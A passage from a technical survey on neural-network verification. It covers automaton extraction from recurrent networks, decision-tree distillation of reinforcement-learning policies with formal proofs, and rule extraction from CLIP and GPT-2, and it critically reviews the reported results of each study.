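On the ten-state, three-letter GRUs, extraction using Omlin and Giles's grid with two intervals per number had not finished after 1,000 seconds. The partial automata often had more than 60,000 states, yet they covered almost no strings of length 1,000 because nearly every such string needed a transition they lacked. On the strings they covered, they were often more than 99% accurate. A grid can therefore describe such a network, though this one had so many cells that nearly every vector may have had a cell to itself.

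Weiss and colleagues also compared the partition with random sampling as a way to answer equivalence queries. They trained a GRU and an LSTM on balanced parentheses with letters scattered among them. No finite automaton can recognise unlimited nesting, but each counterexample led L* to an automaton that handled one more level. In 400 seconds, the partition led to automata that handled eight levels and matched 99.98% of the training strings. With random sampling, the automata handled only two levels for the GRU and three for the LSTM, and matched 87% and 94% of the strings.

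### Strings that fool a perfect classifier

Both parentheses networks had classified all of their roughly 44,600 training strings correctly. But the GRU accepted an unbalanced string with a "v" inside nested parentheses. This string was the second-to-last counterexample for the GRU, and random sampling did not find it.

An LSTM trained to recognise simple e-mail addresses had 100% accuracy on 40,000 training strings and 2,000 test strings. In a 1.6-second search, the extraction method found that the network wrongly accepts "25.net", and the network also accepts "2hs.net" and "5x.nem". Random sampling found no counterexample in 400 seconds except the valid address that the researchers had supplied. With 38 possible characters, only about one random string in two million ends in ".net", so random strings hardly ever look like addresses. The test strings came from the same generator as the training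 strings, which explains how the network could score perfectly on the test and still make such simple errors.

A counterexample shows that the automaton and the network disagree, but either could be wrong about the intended language, so someone who knows the intended rule has to check which one is. Of the seven strings the method generated for the e-mail network, the network misclassified three. It correctly rejected the other four, including "@@y.net", all of which the proposed automaton wrongly accepted.

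In another experiment, a network had to accept strings with one or more each of 1s, 2s, 3s, 4s and 5s, in that order, with letters anywhere among them. It also scored 100% on its training and test data. L* proposed the correct automaton for this language after 9.5 seconds. The program kept splitting blocks for another 85 seconds and then found that the network accepts "aca11", which has no 2, 3, 4 or 5. Anyone who stopped at the first proposal would have wrongly concluded that the network had learned the rule.

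These errors differ from the adversarial images in earlier sections, where the small change shouldn't affect the answer. Deleting the "@" from "0@m.com" is a small change that makes a valid address invalid. A network that accepts both has failed to learn that the "@" matters. Training it on more invalid addresses that lack an "@" might correct this, but training it to ignore small changes could make it worse.

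### When the two automata agree

If the exploration finds no conflict, the proposal and the partition's automaton are equivalent, but this doesn't prove that either is equivalent to the network. The program follows one vector from each block, and another vector in the same block could lead somewhere else. This happened when the program accepted a two-state automaton for a five-state language. Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav leave such a proof to future work in *Extracting automata from recurrent neural networks using queries and counterexamples (extended version)* (2022). They also point out that some recurrent networks can count, in which case there may be no finite automaton that matches them.

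Networks that have learned the wrong rule tend to produce large automata. For the e-mail network, L* proposed a 134-state automaton after 178 seconds, and it did little better than chance on the training strings. Other large automata were accurate. The automaton for the network that accepted "aca11" grew to 118 states, and one for a network trained on simple lists in the JSON data format grew to 441. Both matched their networks on every training string. L* adds a state only when the network's outputs require it, so the number of states reflects how complicated the network's behaviour is, but few people could find the mistake by reading an automaton with 441 states.

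L* also needs a finite alphabet, which rules out inputs such as sensor readings. In *Passive Learning of Lattice Automata from Recurrent Neural Networks*, Slimi, Le Gall and Lemesle (2025) label an automaton's transitions with intervals instead of symbols. They record the network's states on sample sequences, build a tree of those sequences, and merge states that give the same answer and have vectors pointing in similar directions. On seven variants of the Tomita languages with numbers from −10 to 10 as symbols, the automata matched the networks on every test sequence. But these languages depend only on whether each number is negative, so a cut at zero reduces them to two symbols. The user must choose such cuts, and Slimi and colleagues warn that the automaton may accept sequences the network rejects.

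### Small changes to strings

The distance measure used for images doesn't suit strings. *Verification of Recurrent Neural Networks Through Rule Extraction* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2018) instead uses edit distance, the smallest number of insertions, deletions and substitutions that turns one string into another. It also requires that a perturbation leave the correct label unchanged, and checks this with an automaton for the language.

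They first measure how much room a language leaves for such perturbations. For strings of length N, they average the distance from each accepted string to the nearest rejected one, do the same from rejected to accepted, and take the mean of the two averages. For a language that accepts only strings of 1s, the one accepted string of length 8 is a single edit from a rejected one. The 255 rejected strings contain 4.02 zeros on average, each of which needs an edit, so the result is (1 + 4.02)/2 = 2.51. This value grows without limit as the strings get longer. For the language of strings with an even number of 0s and an even number of 1s, the result is always 1, because a single substitution always changes the label.

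In four of the seven Tomita languages, nearly every edit to an accepted string makes it invalid, which leaves hardly any legitimate perturbations to test. Wang and colleagues tested five kinds of network on the other three languages, using strings of length 200 and single edits. A string of 200 binary symbols has at most 602 neighbours one edit away. A program can run the network on all of them, so checking the network's robustness to single edits of that string doesn't require a solver.

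The networks were very robust in 29 of the 30 combinations of network, language and label, with at least 96% of the tested strings having no adversarial neighbour. The exception was an Elman network, the simplest kind, on the third Tomita language, in which an odd run of 1s must not be followed by an odd run of 0s. Only 4% of its accepted strings were robust. The networks had trained on much shorter strings, and Wang and colleagues attribute the result to the Elman network's failure to generalise to long ones. If so, this too is partly a failure to learn the language. Two designs that multiply the state by the input, instead of adding them, had no adversarial strings.

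The automata in this test were the true ones for each language, not extracted ones, despite the paper's title. Wang and colleagues suggest using an extracted automaton when the true one is unknown, but this works only if the extracted automaton is closer to the intended language than the network is. An automaton that matched the network perfectly would share all its errors and reveal none of them, while an unfaithful one would flag correct outputs as errors. When the researchers mislabelled four training strings, an automaton extracted by clustering from one of the two multiplying networks had a fidelity of only 40%.

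### Checking a property during extraction

Often people don't need to know a network's whole language, only whether it obeys a particular rule, such as "every string the network accepts contains an @", which a two-state automaton can express. Khmelnitsky, Neider and colleagues (2022), in *Analysis of recurrent neural networks via property-directed verification of surrogate models*, check such a rule against every automaton that L* proposes, instead of waiting for the extraction to finish.

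1. L* queries the network and proposes an automaton.
2. A standard algorithm checks whether every string that the automaton accepts obeys the rule. For finite automata, this check is exact and fast.
3. If a string breaks the rule, the program runs the network on it. If the network accepts it too, the network violates the rule and the search is over. Otherwise the automaton was wrong, and the string goes back to L* as a counterexample.
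4. If the automaton obeys the rule, the program draws random strings and looks for one that the network accepts and the automaton rejects. Such a string also goes back to L*. If there is none in the sample, the program reports that the network satisfies the rule.

A reported violation is certain, because the program has run the network on the string. If the program instead reports that the rule is satisfied, the researchers' settings give 99.95% confidence that fewer than 0.05% of random strings violate it. The first random check needs about 16,600 strings to reach this confidence, and each later check needs about 1,400 more than the one before.

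Khmelnitsky and colleagues trained 30 networks on random automata and checked 138 rules, with a ten-minute limit for each. They compared their method with purely random testing and with extracting a complete automaton first.

| Method | Average time | Violations found | Average length of counterexample | Average queries to the network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random testing | 92 s | 122 | 111 | 286,063 |
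| Extract first, then check | 444 s | 30 | 7 | 3,701,916 |
| Check during extraction | 21 s | 109 | 11 | 28,318 |

Checking during extraction was the fastest method, and its counterexamples were a tenth as long as those from random testing. But random testing found violations of at least 13 rules for which this method found none. If the average of 21 seconds includes the runs that reached the time limit, at most four runs can have reached it, so the method must have reported "satisfied" for at least nine rules that the networks violated. This is compatible with the guarantee, which allows for rare violations.

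The guarantee can be very weak when the strings of interest are rare. A network that accepted every string ending in ".net", with or without an "@", would violate the rule on fewer than one random string in two million, far below the 0.05% that the guarantee allows. In a separate comparison, drawing strings from the proposed automaton found 109 violations in less than half the time that ordinary random strings took to find 94. The guarantee then applies to strings drawn from the automaton.

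The extracted automaton can also turn one counterexample into many. In one case, the network wrongly accepted "abcee", and the automaton had a loop that returned to the same state after reading "abce". The researchers repeated the loop up to 100 times before the final "e", and the network wrongly accepted every resulting string. They found loops like this for 81 of the 109 counterexamples. A developer learns more from such a loop than from a single bad string, because the loop points to a pattern the network handles wrongly.

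The method can also check robustness, because the strings within a few edits of a given string form a regular language. Changing five letters of a 500-letter string over a two-letter alphabet gives about 255 billion strings, too many to test individually. On two simple languages, the method took 15.7 seconds on average to report that a network was robust, compared with 24.0 and 32.5 seconds for two sampling methods. However, the paper's definition of robustness requires only that adversarial strings make up less than 1% of all random strings. Any network meets this condition for a long string, because the strings within a few edits of it are a minute fraction of all strings. A useful guarantee has to limit the share of adversarial strings within this neighbourhood, from which the two sampling methods drew their strings.

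Other researchers use only the network's answers, not its state vectors. Mayr and Yovine (2018), in *Regular Inference on Artificial Neural Networks*, answer L*'s equivalence queries with random strings, which gives an automaton that is probably approximately correct for the network. *On-the-fly Black-Box Probably Approximately Correct Checking of Recurrent Neural Networks* shows how to learn only the strings that the network accepts and a given rule forbids. If the learned automaton accepts nothing, the probability that the network violates the rule is bounded. If it accepts any string, the network certainly violates the rule, and the automaton describes the errors.

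### Strings the extraction never asks about

Finite automata can't describe unlimited nesting, so researchers have also extracted grammars for nested languages, such as arithmetic expressions. An earlier method, VPL*, queries the network only on strings whose parentheses match, and assumes that it rejects all others. Da Silva and Yovine (2026) removed that assumption in *Learning of Tree Automata applied to Neural Language Acceptors*. On a transformer trained to recognise balanced parentheses, the approach of VPL* gave a two-rule grammar that describes the intended language exactly. Their version also tried 12,001 unbalanced strings, and the network accepted 9,535 of them, so a reader of the two-rule grammar would have wrongly concluded that the network had learned the language. The learning algorithm chose these strings, so they don't give an error rate for unbalanced strings in general.

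### Proofs about the recurrent network itself

A proof that covers every sequence has to use the network's own weights. Jacoby, Barrett and Katz (2020), in *Verifying Recurrent Neural Networks using Invariant Inference*, do this without an automaton by looking for invariants, conditions on the state vector that remain true at every step. For the small network at the start of this section, "h is between 0 and 1" is an invariant. It is true at the start, and each symbol x between 0 and 1 preserves it, because the new h is the distance between the old h and x. A single step is an ordinary feed-forward network, so a solver such as Marabou can prove that the step preserves the invariant. The invariant therefore holds for sequences of every length.

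The hard part is finding an invariant strong enough to imply the desired property, much as finding the right layer property was for split proofs. Jacoby and colleagues infer invariants automatically and report that their prototype is orders of magnitude faster than earlier methods. According to Khmelnitsky and colleagues, the prototype verifies properties only within a set time interval, while a finite automaton can express rules about sequences of any length.

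## Decision trees distilled from control policies

A network that controls a machine also processes a sequence of inputs, but its decisions affect which inputs come next. In *Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction*, Bastani, Pu and Solar-Lezama (2018) introduced VIPER, an algorithm that distils such a network into a decision tree. They then proved properties of the tree, which can replace the network.

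### Policies, Q-values and imitation learning

A policy picks an action for every state. In cart-pole, a standard test task, a pole is hinged to the top of a cart, and the policy pushes the cart left or right to keep the pole upright. The state consists of the cart's position and velocity and the pole's angle and angular velocity. Reinforcement learning gives the policy a reward after each step, here 1 point if the pole is still up, and adjusts the policy to increase the total reward.

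The Q-value Q(s, a) is the expected total reward from taking action a in state s and following the policy from then on. V(s) is the expected total from following the policy from s, so V(s) − Q(s, a) is the expected reward lost by taking action a once. In the cart-pole task, a push in the wrong direction loses almost nothing when the pole is upright and still, because the next push can correct it. If the pole is about to fall with 150 steps to go, the wrong push can lose 150 points.

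Imitation learning trains a student to copy a teacher's actions. The simplest version trains only on states the teacher visited. A student trained this way may make a small mistake, reach a state unlike any in its training data, and then make a larger mistake. DAGGER, which Ross, Gordon and Bagnell published in 2011, reduces this problem by running the student, labelling each state it reaches with the action the teacher would take there, and retraining on all the data collected so far.

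### How VIPER builds a tree

VIPER adds Q-values to DAGGER, so that the tree learns most from the states where a mistake would be expensive.

1. Run the current policy several times and record the states it visits. The first round uses the network, and each later round uses the latest tree.
2. Label these states with the network's actions and add them to the data from earlier rounds.
3. Draw a training set from the data, choosing each state with a probability proportional to V(s) − min Q(s, a), the cost of the worst possible action there.
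4. Train a tree on this set with CART, and return to step 1.

VIPER weights each state by how many points the worst action would lose, so a state where it loses 150 points is 50 times as likely to enter the training set as a state where it loses 3. When a network gives action probabilities instead of Q-values, VIPER uses their logarithms. After a fixed number of rounds, VIPER keeps the tree that performed best.

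### Always left or always right

Bastani and colleagues use a simple game to show why the number of errors is a poor measure of a policy. In one version, a player starts in the middle of a corridor and has 30 steps. A prize of 29.5 points lies nine steps to the right. A side door eight steps to the left leads down to a prize of 30 points, and the corridor ends one step past the door, with no prize there. The best policy, which serves as the teacher, moves left to the door and then down.

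If the student can only be "always left" or "always right", counting its disagreements with the teacher favours the worse policy. "Always left" agrees with the teacher at nine of the ten positions it visits, but it walks past the door and scores 0. "Always right" agrees at only one of its ten positions but scores 29.5.

Adding up the losses at each step ranks the policies correctly. The first eight steps to the right lose no reward, because the player could still turn round and reach the door in time. The ninth loses 0.5, and under "always left" the step past the door loses 30. Bastani and colleagues prove that these losses always add up to the difference between the teacher's reward and the student's.

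VIPER's weights only approximate these losses, because they use the worst action in each state instead of the student's action. The approximation isn't good enough for the corridor game, where choosing an action that a position doesn't offer ends the game with no prize, so trying to go down loses 30 at almost every position. The weights are therefore equal wherever the door is still within reach, and the weighted errors are 30 for "always left" and 270 for "always right". VIPER would still select "always left", the worse policy, in the example that motivates the method. The weights are more useful in tasks like cart-pole, where in many states no single action does much harm.

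### The robustness radius of a tree

Each leaf of an ordinary decision tree covers a box of states, which makes the robustness radius easy to compute. The distance from a state to a leaf is the largest change that any one input needs for the state to enter the leaf's box. The radius is the smallest distance from the state to a leaf with a different action.

Suppose a tree controls a paddle that moves up and down. The tree's inputs are d, the ball's height above the paddle, and v, the ball's upward speed.

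| Leaf | Condition | Action |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | d > 2 | up |
| 2 | d ≤ 2 and v ≤ 1 | stay |
| 3 | d ≤ −1 and v > 1 | stay |
| 4 | −1 < d ≤ 2 and v > 1 | up |

At d = −3 and v = 0, the tree chooses "stay". To reach leaf 1, d has to rise by 5. To reach leaf 4, d has to rise by 2 and v by 1, and since both can change at once, the distance is 2. Leaf 3 is 1 away, but its action is also "stay", so it doesn't count. The radius is therefore 2.

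Bastani and colleagues compute the distance to each leaf with a linear program. Their printed formula maximises ε but should minimise it, because any ε larger than the distance also satisfies the constraints, so the maximum would be infinite.

A radius guarantees only one decision. *A Survey on the Verification of Reinforcement Learning Policies* (2026) calls such checks step-wise because they ignore what happens after the action, and describes them as the most mature kind of policy verification.

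### Four tasks

Bastani and colleagues tried VIPER on the Atari game Pong, a simplified Pong, cart-pole and half-cheetah, a simulated running robot.

| Task | Nodes in tree | Tree's score | Network's score | Proved for the tree |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Atari Pong | 769 | 21 | 21 | robustness radius at five states |
| Toy Pong | 31 | 250 | 250 | never loses, after a repair |
| Cart-pole | 3 | 200 | 200 | pole stays up for ten steps |
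| Half-cheetah | 9,757 | 4,014 | 4,189 | nothing |

In Atari Pong, the network plays from screen images, but the tree uses seven numbers that describe the ball and the paddle. The tree's radius at five random states ranged from 0.5 to 2.8, and each took less than 3 seconds to compute. For comparison, the researchers trained a separate network on the same seven numbers and ran the solver Reluplex on it. Finding the radius to within 0.1 took 12, 136, 641 and 649 seconds for four of the states, and Reluplex timed out after an hour on the fifth. Solvers have improved greatly since then, so the gap would probably be smaller now.

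Using costs also kept the tree small. DAGGER, which only counted errors, needed 7,967 nodes for a perfect score, and computing the radius for that tree took 36 to 40 seconds per state.

### A flaw that only the tree had

Proving that a policy wins requires equations for how the game responds to each action. Bastani and colleagues had none for Atari Pong, so they wrote a toy version in which a wall replaces the opponent and the player loses if the ball gets past the paddle. The ball moves in straight lines and the tree makes simple comparisons, so both can be written as linear conditions. Z3, a solver for logical formulas that contain arithmetic, can check these exactly.

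It is enough to prove that a ball starting in the upper half of the screen always returns there within 40 steps, because the same argument then applies to the next 40 steps, and so on for a game of any length. The limit is 40 because the screen is 20 units high and the ball's vertical speed is assumed to be at least 1, so crossing the screen twice takes at most 40 steps.

The 31-node tree had a perfect average over 50 games, but Z3 found a starting position from which it loses. When the ball starts near the edge of the screen, the paddle swings back and forth and can miss it. Adding a test at the top of the tree that chooses a safer action in the faulty region fixes this, as does making the paddle one unit longer. Z3 proved that the player never loses with either repair, and every check took less than 5 seconds.

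The original network did not lose from that starting position, so distillation introduced the flaw. Bastani and colleagues note that the network may have other undiscovered flaws. Anyone who wants the guarantee must therefore use the repaired tree to play instead of the network.

### Ten steps of cart-pole

For cart-pole, Z3 took 1.5 seconds to prove that the tree keeps the pole close to upright for ten steps if all four inputs start within 0.05 of zero. A full run lasts 200 steps. The proof replaces the equations of motion with a linear approximation, which is accurate while the pole is nearly upright, so the guarantee strictly applies only to the linear model.

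Ten steps were too few to reveal much. In *VESPA*, König, Marton and colleagues (2026) extracted 21 trees with VIPER for a standard version of the task and checked them over 200 steps, using bounds that cover the full equations. They could not prove any of the trees safe, and for 20 they found starting states from which the pole fell or the cart left the track.

Many of those trees were too small to balance the pole well, which makes the total less surprising. But three had nearly perfect average scores and passed the ten-step check, and two of these three also failed in actual runs. One failed from only 12 of 100 million random starting states, so a test of 1,000 runs would almost certainly have missed the failure.

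Bastani and colleagues also wanted to prove stability, meaning that the cart and pole come to rest in the centre, rather than the pole merely staying up. Neither their first tree nor the network it was distilled from was stable. They therefore distilled a different teacher, a controller computed from the equations of motion using standard control theory. In the resulting 3-node tree, each leaf holds a formula for the force instead of a fixed action.

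To prove stability, one looks for a Lyapunov function, a measure similar to energy that is zero at the goal, positive everywhere else, and always falling as the system moves. A computer found such a function in 3.9 seconds, again for an approximation of the equations, though a much closer one. The region where stability is proved includes every state in which all four numbers are within 0.03 of zero.

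The proof covers only states in the leaf that contains the goal, so it is about a single linear formula. The general method also has a gap, because it includes every state in that leaf from which the linear formula would reach the goal, but the system might cross into another leaf on the way, where the tree uses a different formula. The argument holds only for a region that lies entirely inside the leaf and that the system cannot leave.

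### Why fidelity doesn't carry a proof back

If the network stays in control, a very faithful tree might have nearly the same safety properties. *Formal Verification of Learned Multi-Agent Communication Policies via Decision Tree Distillation* (Farooq and Iqbal, 2026) tests this idea on networks that steer a team of drones on a 20 × 20 grid. The drones exchange messages and have to reach three targets without colliding. The trees have about 1,800 branching points per drone and 97.9% fidelity. A probabilistic model checker calculated a 0.3% chance of a collision per run, below the limit of 1%.

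The paper also gives a bound on the same probability for the networks:

network's probability ≤ tree's probability + H × (1 − fidelity),

where H is the number of steps in a run. The bound assumes the worst case, in which any disagreement can cause a collision. With 200 steps, it gives 0.003 + 200 × 0.021, or about 4.2. A probability can never exceed 1, so this bound is useless, as Farooq and Iqbal acknowledge. To keep the result below 1%, fidelity would have to be above 99.996%.

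They therefore simulated the networks directly and found collisions in 0.2% of runs. This is good evidence about the networks, but it would be just as strong without the tree. The figure for the tree isn't a strict guarantee either, because the model relies on sample runs to estimate how the other drones behave. For seven drones, they put the worst-case error from this at 1.68 percentage points and state that the total stays well below the 1% limit, although the error alone exceeds that limit.

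### Better students

Later researchers tried to improve the student's form and the way it learns. A tree that tests one input at a time needs many steps to follow a slanted boundary. *MoËT* (Vasic, Petrovic and colleagues, 2019) uses several small trees and chooses between them using weighted sums of the inputs. In the paper's example, a player on a grid should leave by the left door when below the diagonal and by the right door when above it. A VIPER tree needs 9 nodes for this on a 5 × 5 grid and 21 on a 10 × 10 grid, while MoËT needs one test of a weighted sum on either grid.

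On cart-pole, the best version of their model had over 99% fidelity, compared with 97% for VIPER. It amounts to a single rule that pushes right if

2.18 × position + 7.22 × velocity + 20.64 × angle + 25.33 × angular velocity > −1

and left otherwise. If one weighted sum can do the job perfectly, cart-pole is a very easy test of distillation. Z3 verified these models in 5.5 to 336 seconds, taking longer as the number of trees grew, but Vasic and colleagues kept the ten-step limit and the linear approximation. On a harder task, landing a spacecraft, their best model scored over 260 and the best VIPER tree about 215, while the teacher averaged only 191. Both students were the best of many attempts, which flatters them, but a student can evidently outperform its teacher.

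*Neural-to-Tree Policy Distillation with Policy Improvement Criterion* (Li, Yu and colleagues, 2021) changed how the tree chooses its tests. Its method, Dpic, gives each action its own penalty, whereas VIPER's weights depend only on the worst action. In the corridor game, Dpic would correctly favour "always right". On Atari Pong, with tree size limited to 80, Dpic got a perfect score after learning only from the teacher's games. A version of VIPER restricted to the same games scored −7.6, which shows how much VIPER relies on running the tree and correcting it.

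The full VIPER did about as well as Dpic on Pong, but Dpic's tree visited states more similar to the teacher's. On three simpler tasks, Li and colleagues' methods had the highest average score in 15 of 18 comparisons. However, they tested four versions against three other methods, and some of the gaps are tiny.

Liu, Chen and Tan (2023), in *Fidelity-Induced Interpretable Policy Extraction for Reinforcement Learning*, object that VIPER optimizes reward at the expense of fidelity, so its trees can't be trusted to explain the network. Their method, FIPE, subtracts a penalty from the reward whenever the student differs from the teacher. They tested it on battles in the strategy game StarCraft II, with three or eight soldiers on each side.

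| Student | Wins, 3 soldiers | Fidelity, 3 soldiers | Wins, 8 soldiers | Fidelity, 8 soldiers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DAGGER tree | 77.2% | 71.7% | 22.8% | 76.7% |
| VIPER tree | 77.8% | 66.0% | 0.7% | 76.5% |
| FIPE tree | 87.7% | 89.3% | 24.0% | 79.1% |
| FIPE support vector machine | 86.2% | 90.3% | 78.8% | 76.9% |

In the smaller battle, FIPE's tree is much more faithful than VIPER's and wins more often. In the larger one, VIPER's tree and the support vector machine have almost the same fidelity, but the tree wins fewer than 1 battle in 100 and the support vector machine wins nearly 4 in 5. As in the corridor game, the number of disagreements is a poor guide to how well a student plays. The larger battle seems too complex for trees trained in any of these ways.

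Liu and colleagues' objection, like Rudin's to surrogates in general, no longer applies if the tree replaces the network.

### Training the tree without a teacher

If people will use the tree itself, it may not need a teacher. Training a tree directly looked unpromising in 2018, when Bastani and colleagues tried an older method of doing so on cart-pole and it scored only 104 out of 200 after 200,000 runs. *Optimizing Interpretable Decision Tree Policies for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) notes that VIPER works well in most environments but needs a good teacher trained with Q-values, which some tasks don't allow.

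In *SPOT*, Xiong, Chumpitaz-Flores and colleagues (2025) make a more basic objection, which they call the imitation gap. The best policy may be too complex for a small tree, and a small tree trained to copy it can use up its few tests on details that hardly affect the reward. The corridor game is an extreme case, because the best one-action policy is "always go right" even though the teacher never goes right.

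For tasks with a finite list of states and known probabilities, one can search for the best small tree directly. *Optimal Decision Tree Policies for Markov Decision Processes* (2023) does this with integer programming and finds that VIPER's trees, though much smaller than DAGGER's, are not the best for their size. Xiong and colleagues report that this approach handles roughly 1,000 to 10,000 states, and that on tic-tac-toe it took hours to outperform VIPER. SPOT is about ten times faster because it alternates between evaluating the current tree and finding the best tree for those values. Neither method can handle a task like cart-pole directly, because its states are continuous.

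*Mitigating Information Loss in Tree-Based Reinforcement Learning via Direct Optimization* (Marton, Grams and colleagues, 2024) introduces SYMPOL, a method that trains a tree by gradient descent. The tree uses ordinary yes-or-no tests when it acts, but SYMPOL treats them as smooth functions when calculating how to adjust the thresholds. Unlike the soft decision trees in an earlier section, the tree always follows a single path and needs no conversion after training.

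The researchers compared SYMPOL with trees distilled from a network by a simplified version of VIPER, which they found performed similarly to the full version for small trees. Higher scores are better, so negative scores are better when they are closer to zero.

| Task | Network | Distilled tree (about 290 nodes) | SYMPOL tree (about 50 nodes) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cart-pole | 500 | 476 | 500 |
| Mountain car | 95 | 96 | 94 |
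| Pendulum | −191 | −854 | −323 |
| Spacecraft landing | 241 | −150 | −57 |

The sizes are averages over all the tasks. Direct training helped most on the pendulum and the spacecraft, but both trees were still far worse than the network at landing. The much better landing scores in Vasic and colleagues' study came from VIPER trees that were allowed up to 20 levels, so much of the loss here may come from keeping the trees small.

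Someone who reads a small tree can also spot its mistakes. In one task, a player has to reach a goal without stepping into lava, and SYMPOL's tree always succeeded. But the tests at its nodes showed that it had only learned to follow the wall and avoid lava, which happened to lead to the goal. When the researchers moved the goal and the lava, the player got stuck. A new tree trained with random positions succeeded there too. A distilled tree might have revealed the same problem, but researchers would then have to check whether the network had it too.

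### Repairing a tree with its counterexamples

Bastani and colleagues repaired their toy Pong tree by hand and suggested automatic repair as future work. VESPA, a system by König and colleagues, automatically repairs trees trained with SYMPOL.

Its verifier starts with a box that contains every starting state. It cuts the box along the tree's tests so that each piece has a single action, computes for each piece a new box that contains every state reachable in one step, and repeats. Suppose the tree moves an object right by 0.5 if its position is at most 0 and left by 0.5 otherwise, and the object starts between −1 and 1. After one step, both pieces lie between −0.5 and 0.5, and no later step leads out of that range. In most tasks, the number of pieces grows instead, and the verifier may run out of memory.

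If a piece enters an unsafe region, VESPA traces it back to earlier states, going back ten steps for cart-pole. It then trains the tree further, with half of the practice runs starting from those states, and verifies the new tree. If runs from a given start fail only once in ten million, ordinary training would rarely include this practice.

On cart-pole, the average number of steps the verifier could prove safe rose from 63.8 to at least 92.7. With the same extra training but no counterexamples, it rose to at least 85.2. The verifier could not prove any of the trees safe for all 200 steps, mostly because it ran out of memory. The repaired trees' average score fell from 496 to 423 out of 500. König and colleagues suggest this happened because the practice runs stopped at step 200 while the scored runs went on to step 500.

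The results were better on mountain car, where a car must rock back and forth to build up enough speed to climb a hill. None of the 12 original trees provably reached the top within 200 steps from every starting position. After repair, 53 of 60 runs ended with a full proof, compared with 46 of 60 without counterexamples, so most of the improvement came from alternating between training and verification. The average score also rose from 84 to 92. The proofs apply directly to the tree that drives the car, so there is no need to compare it with a network, but they assume that the simulator's equations describe the car correctly.

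## Rules from transformers and vision-language models

Today's language models and many image models use transformers, which often have billions of weights. Researchers have extracted rules from some smaller transformers but have proved useful bounds on accuracy only for very small ones.

A transformer splits its input into tokens, such as words or image patches, and keeps a list of numbers for each token. Each layer updates these lists in two steps. First, attention heads move information between tokens. For each token, a head assigns the tokens it can draw on weights that add up to 1, and computes a weighted average of information from their lists. Then a small feed-forward network, the MLP (multilayer perceptron), processes each token's list separately. A single neuron in a large model often responds to several unrelated things, so researchers describe the lists using learned features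 instead. A feature is a direction in the space of these lists that ideally corresponds to one thing, such as "Canadian city". To find features, researchers usually train a sparse autoencoder, a separate network that learns to reconstruct each list from a few of its thousands of features.

### Predicting CLIP's mistakes

CLIP, an OpenAI model, scores how well a caption fits an image, so it can classify an image by choosing the best of several captions. One test of Prophecy, the tool that learns rules from neuron activations, was to predict when a version of CLIP with about 430 million weights would be wrong. *Prophecy* reports that this version was right on 98.12% of 5,173 images of cars and trucks, which implies 97 errors. The test used all the misclassified images and 400 that CLIP had classified correctly.

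For each image, they recorded 263,168 activations at the 18th layer of CLIP's image network. Collecting the activations took 262 seconds and learning the rules took another 81, so speed was not an obstacle. The rule for errors combines three thresholds and the rule for correct answers combines six. Neither made a mistake on the training images. The published percentages imply these counts for the 149 test images, of which CLIP had classified 100 correctly:

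| Rule predicts that CLIP is | Images that satisfy the rule | Rule is right on | Precision | Share of such images in the test set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| correct | 103 | 69 | 67.0% | 67.1% |
| wrong | 11 | 4 | 36.4% | 32.9% |

The rule for correct answers is therefore no more precise than always guessing "correct". The rule for errors found only 4 of the 49 errors, a recall of 8%. Eleven images chosen at random would include 3.6 errors on average, so the rule may have found those four by chance.

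Errors are also much rarer in ordinary use than in this test set. The rule for errors also applied to 7 of the 100 correctly classified images. If it applied at the same rates to new images, and CLIP classified 98% of them correctly, only about 2% of the images flagged by the rule would be errors.

The likely cause is overfitting. With just 348 training images and more than 700 neurons to choose from, a decision tree can easily find a few thresholds that separate the training images by chance.

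The researchers also learned separate rules for correctly and wrongly classified cars and trucks. The rule for correctly classified cars was right on 26 of 44 test images, or 59%, although such images make up only 34% of the test set. But this rule may only separate cars from trucks. Identifying every car and assuming that CLIP classified it correctly would be right for 50 of 71 cars, or 70%. Together, the two rules for errors were right on 4 of 12 images.

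The paper presents these rules as a sign of potential and does not report proving any of them with a solver. The rules are regularities in the training data, and the tests give no evidence that they can predict CLIP's errors.

### Rules for attention features

Friedman, Bhaskar and colleagues (2025), in *Extracting Rule-based Descriptions of Attention Features in Transformers*, looked for rules about the inner workings of a model instead of its final answers. They studied GPT-2 small, a language model from 2019 with about 124 million weights and 144 attention heads. The post-condition of each rule is that a head activates a particular output feature. The rules take three forms:

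- A skip-gram rule requires one token now and another somewhere before it. One feature in the first layer is active at "then" if "If" came earlier.
- An absence rule describes an earlier token that suppresses the feature. Another first-layer feature is active at the "com" of a web address, but not if "twitter" also appears.
- A counting rule depends on how often something appears. A third feature tends to be more active when the word "games" has occurred several times.

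Two scores, both computed from the head's weights, determine which rules apply. Suppose the current token has feature q and an earlier token has feature k. The attention score measures how strongly this pair draws the head's attention to the earlier token:

attention(q, k) = d_qᵀ W_Qᵀ W_K d_k

The value score measures how much k then contributes to the output feature u:

value(k) = d_kᵀ W_Vᵀ u

Here d_q and d_k are the directions of the two features, and W_Q, W_K and W_V are the head's weight matrices. If both scores are high, the pair gives a skip-gram rule.

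For the web-address feature, "://" has a value score of 0.119 and an attention score of 0.079 with "com". The value score of "twitter" is about zero (−0.007), but its attention score is higher, at 0.097. Because the attention weights add up to 1, any attention to "twitter" reduces the attention to other tokens. If "://" would get a weight of 0.6 without "twitter", and "twitter" takes half the attention, the weight of "://" falls to 0.3. The output feature therefore weakens, even though "twitter" contributes almost nothing to it directly.

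To extract the rules, Friedman and colleagues used a sparse autoencoder with 24,576 features for the input to each layer and trained one with 2,048 features for the output of each head. They then did the following for each output feature they examined:

1. They chose the 100 input features with the highest value scores. For each of these, they chose the 100 features with the highest attention scores. This left 10,000 pairs out of about 600 million.
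2. They ranked the pairs, either by multiplying the two scores or by measuring on sample texts how sensitive the output feature is to each pair.
3. They joined the top pairs with "or", so the description predicts that the feature is active if any of the pairs appears.

Friedman and colleagues tested these descriptions on 100 features per head. About 100 pairs were enough to describe most features well, but later layers needed more pairs and their descriptions were less accurate. The test was fairly easy, because it compared the texts that activate a feature most strongly with random texts that don't activate it. Random texts rarely resemble the activating ones, so the test would seldom expose a rule that applies too often. Friedman and colleagues acknowledge that this kind of test favours recall over precision.

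The skip-gram descriptions also ignore suppression, which seems to be common. Over a fourth of first-layer features have a suppressing token according to one passage in the paper, and over a third according to another. The share grows in later layers. The suppressing feature is present in 5% to 25% of texts that match a skip-gram rule. To test this effect, the researchers put a suppressing word at the start of texts that activated a first-layer feature. The activation fell on average, and it fell further as they added more copies.

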